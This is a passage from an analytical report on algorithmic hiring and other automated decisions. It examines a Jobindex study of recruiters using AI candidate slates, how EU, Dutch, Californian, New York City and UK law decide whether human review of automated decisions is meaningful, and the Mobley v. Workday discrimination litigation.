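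The researchers call the combination "more than the sum of its parts" and suggest that looking at the slate improves the search that follows, though they admit they can't explain how.

The later search could look more balanced even if recruiters searched in exactly the same way. A recruiter who has already picked several men from the slate doesn't need to find them again, so the later search turns up fewer of the men whom a search from scratch would have found. The fair comparison is therefore between complete lists, 0.854 against 0.813, a gain of 0.041, or about four more women for every 100 men. Comparing the two searches, 0.876 against 0.813, is misleading. The paper's text gives the gap between complete lists as 0.063, which is the difference between the two searches, so it is unclear what its significance test for the complete lists tested.

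### Which vacancies recruiters chose to review

Recruiters chose whether to use the slate for each vacancy, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. If they tended to skip it when filling jobs in male-dominated trades, the skipped vacancies would have lower ratios regardless of the slate's effect.

The software produced a slate for every vacancy before the recruiter decided whether to use it, so comparing the slates can help check whether the choice of vacancies explains the gain. The whole-slate ratio was 0.659 for reviewed vacancies and 0.642 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 for skipped ones. For the top of the slate, the same calculation gives 0.71 for reviewed vacancies and 0.68 for skipped ones. The AI's lists were therefore 0.03 to 0.05 more balanced for the vacancies recruiters chose to review, before the recruiters acted on them. That is about the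 size of the 0.041 gain, so the choice of vacancies could account for nearly all of it.

Differences between recruiters could also matter. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, a companion study of 41,390 Jobindex vacancies found that habit and distrust of AI limited recruiters' use of the slate at first, so the early users may have been unusual. Only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance between vacancies came from differences between recruiters, which makes this less of a concern. However, the gender balance of a list of 23 people varies so much by chance that even large differences between recruiters would be hard to detect.

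The claim that AI and human search together beat human search alone is still unproven. Jobindex could settle it by hiding the slate for a random half of its vacancies.

The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI's list is much stronger. The ratio was 0.650 among the candidates they saw on the slate, 0.743 among those whose CVs they opened, and 0.791 among those they contacted. This comparison is between people on the same slates, so the mix of vacancies can't explain the rise.

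### Correcting a bias that recruiters couldn't see

Kaya and Bogers attribute this rise to closer attention, and suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. The diversity explanation is a little odd because Jobindex hid the candidates' gender. But recruiters could sometimes have guessed it from a career history, and the researchers describe masking the search results, but not the full CV that opens when a recruiter clicks on a result.

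Recruiters could also have improved the balance without considering gender. If the weakest matches on the slate were disproportionately men, a recruiter who dropped weak matches would end up with a more balanced list. The AI's ranking offers some evidence for this, because the top of the slate was more balanced than the whole.

The interviews give little sign that recruiters were watching for bias. The interviewers asked people to imagine a search for an IT manager in which only men appeared near the top of the results. Some interviewees objected, but two of the recruiters thought the order would simply reflect their search criteria. Kaya and Bogers point out that none of the ten recruiters considered whether they could tell that a list was too skewed.

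The lists that combined slate and search became more balanced over the 27 months, and the researchers' only explanation is that recruiters learned the slate's strengths and weaknesses. But the slates for those vacancies also became more balanced, although nobody retrained the software. At least part of the trend must have had another cause, such as changes in who was in the database or which vacancies recruiters reviewed.

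### Company data and unknown hires

Mesut Kaya, the lead author, works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two researchers with access to the data. He has an interest in the result. According to the IT University of Copenhagen's *ITU-forskere hjælper jobportal med at gøre rekruttering mere fair*, he told the university that the project had huge potential for the company's business. Still, the result doesn't favour Jobindex, since its software produced less balanced lists than its unaided staff. Outsiders should be able to repeat the analysis, ideally with pools of qualified candidates.

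Jobindex also doesn't know whom employers hired. Its closest measure of outcomes is how candidates replied. 15% responded positively, 14% negatively, and the rest not at all. More balanced lists drew no fewer positive replies, but a positive reply shows only that the candidate liked the job. Jobindex staff told the interviewers that some client companies did not want women with small children or anyone close to retirement. A balanced list sent to such a company could easily end in a biased hire.

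### Why the laboratory results look different

In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people largely copied racially biased recommendations, but recruiters at Jobindex moved away from the AI's bias toward men. At least five differences between the studies could explain the different results.

Expertise does not seem to explain the difference. Hiring experience had no detectable effect among the American participants. Gaudeul and colleagues tested experienced HR and banking professionals, 44% of whom had more than five years in the job, and an AI that favoured men still shifted their choices towards men. Unlike both groups of participants, the Jobindex recruiters had months of practice with one particular tool.

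Time pressure is harder to compare. The American participants had a four-minute limit. Jobindex recruiters had no fixed limit, but they had far more CVs to get through, and the company told them to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. One employee said in an interview that they got distracted at around the 20th CV. Recruiters may well have given each CV less attention than the experiment's participants did. The researchers suspect that workload explains why the ratios vary so much from month to month, but they didn't test this.

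The experiment studied race and the Jobindex analysis studied gender, which may also partly explain their different results. Wilson and colleagues chose race because earlier work had found larger racial than gender gaps in AI résumé screening, so their participants may have faced a stronger bias. This can't be the full explanation, because the European professionals were swayed on gender. The Danish result may not extend to other characteristics, since the Jobindex analysis covers neither age nor ethnicity. Of 246 job seekers who answered a survey for the interview study, 30% said they had experienced unfair treatment, and they blamed age far more often than gender.

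Hiding candidates' identities probably made some difference, but it could have worked in either direction. A recruiter who can't see gender can't act on a preference for men, but also can't notice when the AI's results favor men. Participants in the experiment could see race, so they could have spotted the AI's bias or shared it. Masking didn't produce parity by itself, since recruiters who searched by hand with the names hidden still had a ratio of 0.813.

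The most convincing difference is that Jobindex recruiters could add people, and they found about three-quarters of the people they contacted outside the slate review. The experiment's participants could only choose among the applicants they were given. Those applicants were equally good, so following the AI seemed harmless, whereas candidates at Jobindex differed in quality. When Jobindex recruiters did choose from the slate, their choices still leaned the same way as the AI's, but less strongly.

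An employer that buys a screening tool and gives its recruiters only the shortlist should therefore not expect Jobindex's combined figure. Its recruiters can reject candidates the software proposed but cannot search for people it left out. At Jobindex, rejecting proposed candidates closed slightly more than a quarter of the gap between the top of the slate and parity.

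## How courts and regulators decide whether a human really took part

Jobindex and the British employer in the ICO's example could both say that a person made the final decision. Recruiters at Jobindex opened CVs, turned down many of the software's proposals and found most of their candidates elsewhere. The manager in the ICO's example glanced at applicants marked red and rejected them.

Several laws protect people only from decisions made without real human involvement. Where such a law applies, a rejected applicant may have the right to learn that software made the decision, to find out how the software worked and to have a person reconsider the decision. If a manager's click counts as involvement, the applicant loses those rights and the employer avoids the cost of providing them. Employers therefore have a legal reason to add a reviewer, but not necessarily to choose a good one.

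Discrimination law applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and adding a human reviewer does not change a tool's risk classification under the EU AI Act.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the EU. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, read this right as a ban, so a company can break Article 22 even if nobody has objected.

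The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Companies that rely on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The exceptions are narrower for health data, which would matter to a hospital that let software set triage levels alone.

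European judges have rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let a manager take 500 rejections outside the article by selecting all the applicants and pressing "confirm" once. In SCHUFA they looked at how much the final decision depended on a score, and in a case about Uber drivers they looked at what the reviewers had done.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a version that keeps the word "solely" but widens the contract exception. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An employer with 10,000 applications would no longer have to explain why its staff couldn't read them. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, a November 2026 article by the law firm Mills & Reeve, still describes the existing rule.

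### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions, much as the hiring-software company Workday has argued in its own defence.

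The CJEU had to settle whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated, and whether it significantly affected OQ. It reasoned as follows:

1. "Decision" is a broad enough term to include the calculation of a probability about someone.
2. Software calculated the score automatically, so this decision was solely automated.
3. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Banks therefore drew "strongly" on the score, and it significantly affected the applicant.

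The outcome depended mostly on the first step, where the judges treated the score itself as the decision. If the decision had been the bank's refusal, they would have had to ask what the bank's staff did before refusing. Because the decision was the score, the staff's behaviour had no bearing on whether it was automated. Their behaviour mattered only at the third step, as evidence of how much depended on the score.

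The judges had a practical reason for this. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of its scoring. The bank might have owed her one but generally wouldn't have had the information to provide it.

The ruling gives no percentage for "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what lenders did. Following the score in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but a company whose customers follow its scores 80% of the time can't tell from the judgment whether that is enough. The ruling also did not make credit scoring illegal. The German court still had to decide whether national law validly authorised it.

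### The Uber case: what the reviewers had done

Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only raised a signal. A specialised team then investigated, following internal protocols, and two of its members had to agree before an account was deactivated. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. As described, Uber's process was better than most recruitment processes, which rarely require two people to agree on a rejection.

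The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees in Kraków had, or that they had talked to the drivers before deciding. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the judges' conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, although two people had approved each one.

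The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four plaintiffs succeeded in their claims for information and one did not. The likely reason the fourth failed appears in WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, which describes a case in which Uber's risk team made its final decision after a conversation. A conversation lets the driver explain an odd route or a cancelled trip, and gives the reviewer information the software didn't have.

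The two courts disagreed more about how much Uber had to prove than about what good review looks like. The district court relied on Uber's description of its process, while the appeal court wanted to know what had happened in these cases. The appeal court's approach is much better suited to finding nominal review, because almost any company can produce a sensible protocol. It is also fairer, since drivers cannot find out how long someone in Kraków looked at their file. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

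The drivers won a right to information about the automated decisions, but they did not get their accounts back. Uber could not refuse outright to give the information by citing trade secrets. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber still hadn't complied for two drivers. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, reports that the penalty would grow by €4,000 a day.

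In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Mills & Reeve put the fine at almost 2% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover.

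Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*. Uber also says low ratings led to only 126 deactivations across Europe in 2021.

If the regulator is right about the facts, this case was easier than the one in 2023, because there was no token reviewer to assess. *Automated decisions* (2026), from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber replied that it ended these practices in 2021 and 2022, and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. Being able to dispute a suspension is valuable, but it doesn't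 make the original suspension a human decision, and the driver has already lost income by the time someone reviews the dispute.

### Applying both rulings to an applicant score

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and 50 interview places. A vendor's tool marks 100 applicants green, 300 amber and 600 red. A manager then interviews 45 of the greens, five of the ambers and none of the reds.

Under SCHUFA, the applicants would try to show that the employer drew strongly on the score. Interview rates for each colour are better evidence of this than the rejection of every red applicant, which isn't enough on its own because the employer rejected 95% of all applicants. The employer interviewed 45% of green applicants, less than 2% of ambers and no reds. If the manager's choices had been unrelated to the colours, about 30 of the 50 interviews would have gone to reds.

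Even this doesn't prove that the manager followed the score, because an accurate tool and a careful manager would often prefer the same people, just as accurate triage nurses and accurate software often agree. It helps to check, as in the Uber approach, whether the manager opened the red applications and whether they contained enough information to support a different decision. If the manager saw only the colour, the review was symbolic, regardless of the manager's seniority.

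The case is harder when a manager reads all 1,000 applications properly and still nearly always agrees with the tool. The Uber ruling suggests that a person made these decisions. Under SCHUFA, the score might still count as a decision in its own right, because the CJEU did not say that careful review by bank staff would have changed its answer. It would help an employer in this position to keep examples of applicants it interviewed even though the tool rated them red.

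Companies that supply scores may also have to answer the applicant. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that SCHUFA puts Article 22 duties on the scoring company as well as the lender. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, similarly reads the ruling as covering service providers that generate scores. That would include some vendors of hiring tools, but probably not all.

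SCHUFA was a "controller", meaning that it decided why and how to use people's data, and the question before the CJEU concerned a score that one controller sent to another. Many vendors are "processors", which handle data on a customer's instructions. If an employer chooses the criteria and the vendor only runs the calculation, the employer is the more natural target. A vendor that designs its own scoring method and reuses applicants' data to improve its products looks more like SCHUFA. The model provider is usually further removed, since it neither chooses the criteria nor knows who the applicants are.

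The same reasoning could apply to hospitals in Europe. A triage nurse who examines the patient before entering a triage level would normally pass the test in the Uber case. But if nurses at a hospital accepted the AI's suggested level in almost all cases, a patient could argue that the suggestion itself counted as the decision.

### California: understanding, analysis and authority

California's privacy regulations include a test for whether a human really took part. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), the main rights people gain are notice, a chance to opt out and a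 chance to appeal.

The rules apply only if technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, quotes the final wording. For human involvement, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision; and
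- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier and much broader version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor". The rules would have applied to a recruiter who relied mainly on a score, even one who had read the whole application. This was close to the approach in SCHUFA.

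Businesses objected to the California Privacy Protection Agency's draft rules. In comments the agency published, one critic argued that it had no power to regulate human decisions just because technology had informed them. The IAPP, a professional association, reports that industry, civil society and the state's governor lobbied heavily before the agency's board voted 5–0 for the final rules. Board members said they could revisit the rules.

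The critic's objection was reasonable, since nearly every modern decision about a person involves some software. But the final version includes what the National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception, which it says companies can use to avoid burdensome compliance work.

The Californian exception is demanding, at least on paper. The manager who glances at red applicants fails its second condition, because glancing at a colour is not analysing the application. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed, the Californian test covers power and knowledge fairly well, but it does not mention fatigue, workload or the reviewer's aims.

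It also does not require reviewers to catch any mistakes. Physicians in the first Qazi trial who studied ChatGPT's recommendations would probably have met all three conditions, yet the group given recommendations with planted errors still did much worse.

### New York City: employers judge for themselves

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

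The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person.

The law applies to an employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and gives experience and interview performance 30% each, but not if the employer changes those weights to 30%, 35% and 35%. Most employers don't use exact weights, so a manager can say that the score was one factor among several. The employer itself assesses whether the law applies, and nobody outside the company sees that assessment.

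In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs fell below the threshold. Neither the researchers nor an applicant could tell these employers apart from those that were ignoring the law.

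The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

New York requires a comparison across groups, but exempts employers who say that human judgement counts for more than the score. This threshold is also odd, because in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people with the final say passed on a racial bias that only such a comparison could reveal.

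### The UK: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, such as a fit score for a job applicant. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

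The Act also now lets employers make most significant decisions automatically, provided that they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Mills & Reeve point out that Uber's treatment of its drivers would not necessarily have been lawful under these rules.

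This gives employers less reason to pretend that a person took part. An employer that admits to automated rejections no longer has to fit them into a narrow exception, but it does have to handle applicants' requests for human review.

A different part of the same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks an "opportunity" for a person to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if a reviewer had a reject button but never used it. The button alone isn't enough for an employer, because the human involvement has to be "meaningful".

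The ICO says the reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. People who helped design the scoring model don't count as reviewers, because they did that work long before the applicant applied. Most of the employers who gave evidence to the ICO believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

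In the red, amber and green example, the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though the manager clicked on each one. Green candidates in the same hiring round may have had a real human decision. Separating the two groups is useful because it stops an employer from citing the care it took over its shortlist as evidence of how it treated everyone else. Employers must either review every candidate properly or provide the legal safeguards. The ICO also expects developers to reconsider how they design and market their tools.

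These expectations are not yet settled. The ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the regulator planned to issue final guidance in summer 2026, and its statutory code is unlikely to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. Ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A future government could therefore make the test stricter or much easier to pass.

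The same two reviewers could therefore get different answers in different places:

| Law | Manager who glances at red applicants and rejects them | Manager who reads every application but nearly always agrees with the score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated | Uncertain, because the score may itself be the decision |
| California | Automated | Human |
| New York City | Depends on the weight given to the score | Depends on the weight given to the score |
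| UK | Automated | Probably human |

### Evidence that can expose nominal review

Records are more reliable than a reviewer's own account, because a reviewer accused of rubber-stamping will usually say that they considered each case, and may believe it. In 2019, the ICO suggested that organisations monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output. Data Protection Report (2019), a law firm's blog, notes that these reviewers' decisions could count as solely automated.

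**Seconds per case.** If one manager has 40 hours to review 10,000 applications, that leaves 14.4 seconds for each. This alone shows that the manager can't read them all. But an average can hide how little time some applicants get. A manager who spends five minutes on each of 100 promising applicants and one second on each of the other 900 averages about 31 seconds. Employers should therefore report times separately for applicants the software ranked low.

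The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of whether a human really took part. What the reviewer did before agreeing is more informative. A log like Jobindex's, which recorded whose CVs recruiters opened, can show that a manager rejected 600 people without opening a single application. How staff were treated after disagreeing also matters, because the ICO's early guidance said reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for it.

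Evidence of what the reviewer could see may be the easiest to collect, since a screenshot can be enough. A manager whose screen shows only a name and a red label can't meet California's requirement to analyse other relevant information. The controls on the screen matter too. TriageGO, for example, usually limits overrides to one level, which leaves nurses with real but limited authority to change the result.

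Timing data can help show whether a human really reviewed a decision. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system that matched diagnoses with the tests and treatments the health insurer would pay for. Doctors then signed off the claims it had flagged for denial, often in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

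Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple code-matching, not AI, to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That timing would limit the harm, since a patient may face a bill but has already had the test. Cigna's response doesn't explain how a doctor could assess a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. If these claims needed no medical judgement, it would be more honest to call the denials automated.

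### Does a human oversight requirement make things worse?

Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial tools, because a person appears to be in control. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on a front-line worker rather than on the people who chose the tool.

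Green would instead put the burden on the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that Green's second objection applies to weak tests, not to human oversight itself. If a symbolic review counts as no review, an employer gains nothing by adding one. The Amsterdam appeal court applied such a test, and having two reviewers per case did not help Uber. A strict test can also protect the reviewer. If the records show that a manager had 14 seconds and a red label, it is hard to blame the manager for missing a good applicant.

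This test is a good answer to sham review if someone enforces it. The Uber drivers needed a union, lawyers and an appeal to establish that their reviewers had done very little. Most rejected applicants have none of these and don't know that software scored them. New York's experience suggests that the test will catch few companies if they apply it to themselves.

The reply does much less to answer Green's first objection. Courts and regulators check whether the reviewer was competent, informed and free to disagree, but many of the clinicians and recruiters in the experiments met all three conditions and still followed bad advice. A strict test can show that someone made a genuine effort, but a regulator would have to ask for catch rates and false override rates to learn whether the effort helped. None of the tests in California, New York City or the UK requires an employer to measure either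 rate.

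## Mobley v. Workday: can the company that sells the screening tool be liable?

Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt an employer from discrimination law, but it may affect whether the company that sold the software is also liable. The main case on that question is *Mobley v. Workday*, which a rejected job applicant filed in a federal court in California in February 2023. Workday sells software that more than 11,500 organisations use for tasks such as hiring and payroll. No court has found that its tools discriminated against anyone. So far the judge, Rita Lin, has mainly decided which claims can go ahead and who can join them.

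### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One was a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He says software could infer his race and age from his résumé, which showed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a 1995 graduation date. Many of the jobs also required assessments or personality tests, and he says people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on them.

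Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers that rejected him. An employer turning down one applicant is unremarkable, but all of these employers used Workday.

The 1:50 a.m. rejection email is good evidence that nobody read the application, but weaker evidence that AI rejected it. Ordinary software can reject an applicant just as fast for a wrong answer to an employer's yes/no "kill question." Workday's liability could depend on whether AI or a simple rule like this rejected the application.

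### Why a vendor can count as an employer

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin rejected Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't support any of his theories of why employment law covered Workday. She let him revise it, and in July 2024 she accepted one of the theories.

Mobley relies on three federal laws: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three forbid discrimination by an "employer", and all three define that word to include "any agent" of an employer. The argument then runs as follows:

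1. Deciding which applicants to reject and which to interview is a traditional function of an employer.
2. A company that takes over such a function for an employer becomes its agent. An appeals court had applied this rule to a pension administrator whose life-expectancy tables gave men higher payments than women.
3. Workday's customers allegedly handed over the screening of applicants. Its own website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".
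4. The laws make no distinction between handing the function to a person and handing it to software.
5. Workday is therefore an "employer" under these laws, and applicants can sue it directly.

Judge Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent, because the employer chose the rule and the program only applied it. The same goes for the email service that delivers the rejections. Workday's software allegedly did more, using machine learning to recommend some candidates and reject others. But if an employer's kill question caused Mobley's overnight rejection, Workday was in the same position as the spreadsheet company.

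The judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Agencies find workers for employers, or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because intent requires more than knowing that a tool disadvantages a group.

She accepted the agent theory partly because of a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who unknowingly used the tool would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law didn't reach vendors, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The argument is strong in that example but weaker in Mobley's case, because his surviving claims are for disparate impact. Those claims don't require intent, so applicants could bring similar ones against the employers.

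At this stage of the case, the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's note, says that the agent ruling relied heavily on how much automation and decision-making authority the tools had. Mobley still has to prove both.

### The age-discrimination collective

The federal age law lets people sue as a group if each of them signs up, which lawyers call a collective action. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". She gave that phrase three conditions:

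- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire; and
- the employer received the result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday replied that nobody could meet this definition because its software doesn't recommend anyone. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advert with those in an application and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday appeared to argue that this isn't a recommendation because the employer still has to act on it. Judge Lin answered that a tool can take part in a decision without rejecting people automatically. An applicant whose "low" label reached the employer could therefore belong to the collective even if a recruiter then read the application.

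The judge also treated the injury as happening before the rejection. If a score is biased against older people, an older applicant loses the chance to compete on equal terms, whether or not they were qualified for the job. That loss is enough for the applicant to seek a court order stopping the practice, but not necessarily to seek money.

Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. That figure counts applications rather than people and isn't restricted by age or AI use, as the collective is, so it doesn't measure the collective's size. In July 2025 the judge added applicants scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired the year before, to the collective. More than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

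### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes the two main arguments. The first was that Congress had considered but not passed an amendment that would have explicitly given applicants this right. The second was that the judge need not follow the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court had ended the rule that courts must defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, though the judge could still find the EEOC's reading persuasive.

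Bussing calls Workday's arguments "sketchy", which is too harsh when it comes to age. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have ruled that applicants can't bring these age claims. Those rulings don't bind a court in California, but they make an eventual appeal a serious threat to the largest organised group in the case. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July that Judge Lin had refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

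Law360 also reported, on 1 June, that Workday did not have to hand over bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday tells the press that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. The applicants can't use the privileged data to check this claim, so they need their own expert to estimate the tools' effects from other records. The ruling may also encourage vendors to run bias tests through their lawyers, which would keep the results from employers and applicants.

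On 22 June, Judge Lin let the applicants sue under California's discrimination law as well. Many of them lived and applied for jobs outside California, and Workday argued that the law shouldn't cover, for example, a Texan applying to a Texas employer. But the applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she also rejected the idea that Workday could be liable only if its customer was, because under California law an agent is liable for its own part in hiring.

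The same order allowed a claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. The judge had sent this claim back in March because the complaint didn't explain how software could detect either condition. In the new version, Hughes alleges that software could detect proxies, such as medical leave or a pattern of absence that fits treatment and recovery. This is plausible in principle, since an employment gap is easy to find in a résumé, but the ruling doesn't show that Workday's tools do it. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Workday disputed only whether Hughes was allowed to add the allegations, not whether they were sufficient.

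### Workday's answer

Workday says the claims are false. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process." The spokesperson added that Workday's AI tools don't make hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications. Customers can also leave the AI features off or ignore their output.

Workday made the same argument in court on 10 November 2026, after the applicants asked in September to represent everyone affected by alleged race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday wants the judge to refuse the proposed classes, which it says would include millions of people, and to break up the age collective. The judge will hear both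 motions on 9 March 2027. Infobae reports that if she breaks up the collective, Workday wants the members' claims dismissed in a way that leaves them free to sue individually, which few would find worthwhile over a job they might not have got anyway.

According to Duane Morris, the applicants' expert found disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. These figures measure how hard the gaps are to explain by chance, and are a poor guide to how large the gaps are. If 10% of all applicants advance and each of two groups has a million people, a gap of 18 standard deviations could be 10.4% against 9.6%, which would pass the regulators' 0.8 rule of thumb. With 10,000 people in each group, it would be about 13.8% against 6.2%, which would fail by a wide margin.

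The expert reported disparities in both the grades the software gave and the rejections that followed. The grades are direct evidence about the tool, but the rejections also reflect recruiters' choices and employers' own criteria.

Workday makes a good argument that fewer than one in five of the employers described in the applicants' written statements could have used the AI to score applicants. It says 112 had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not. It also says applicants were rejected or heard nothing at both kinds of employer, but this is weaker evidence because most applications fail at any employer. A better test would be whether the gap in outcomes between groups is wider at employers that had the feature on. Nobody has run this test for age, because the data Workday handed over contain no ages and the applicants' expert did not analyse those data.

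### What turns on human review

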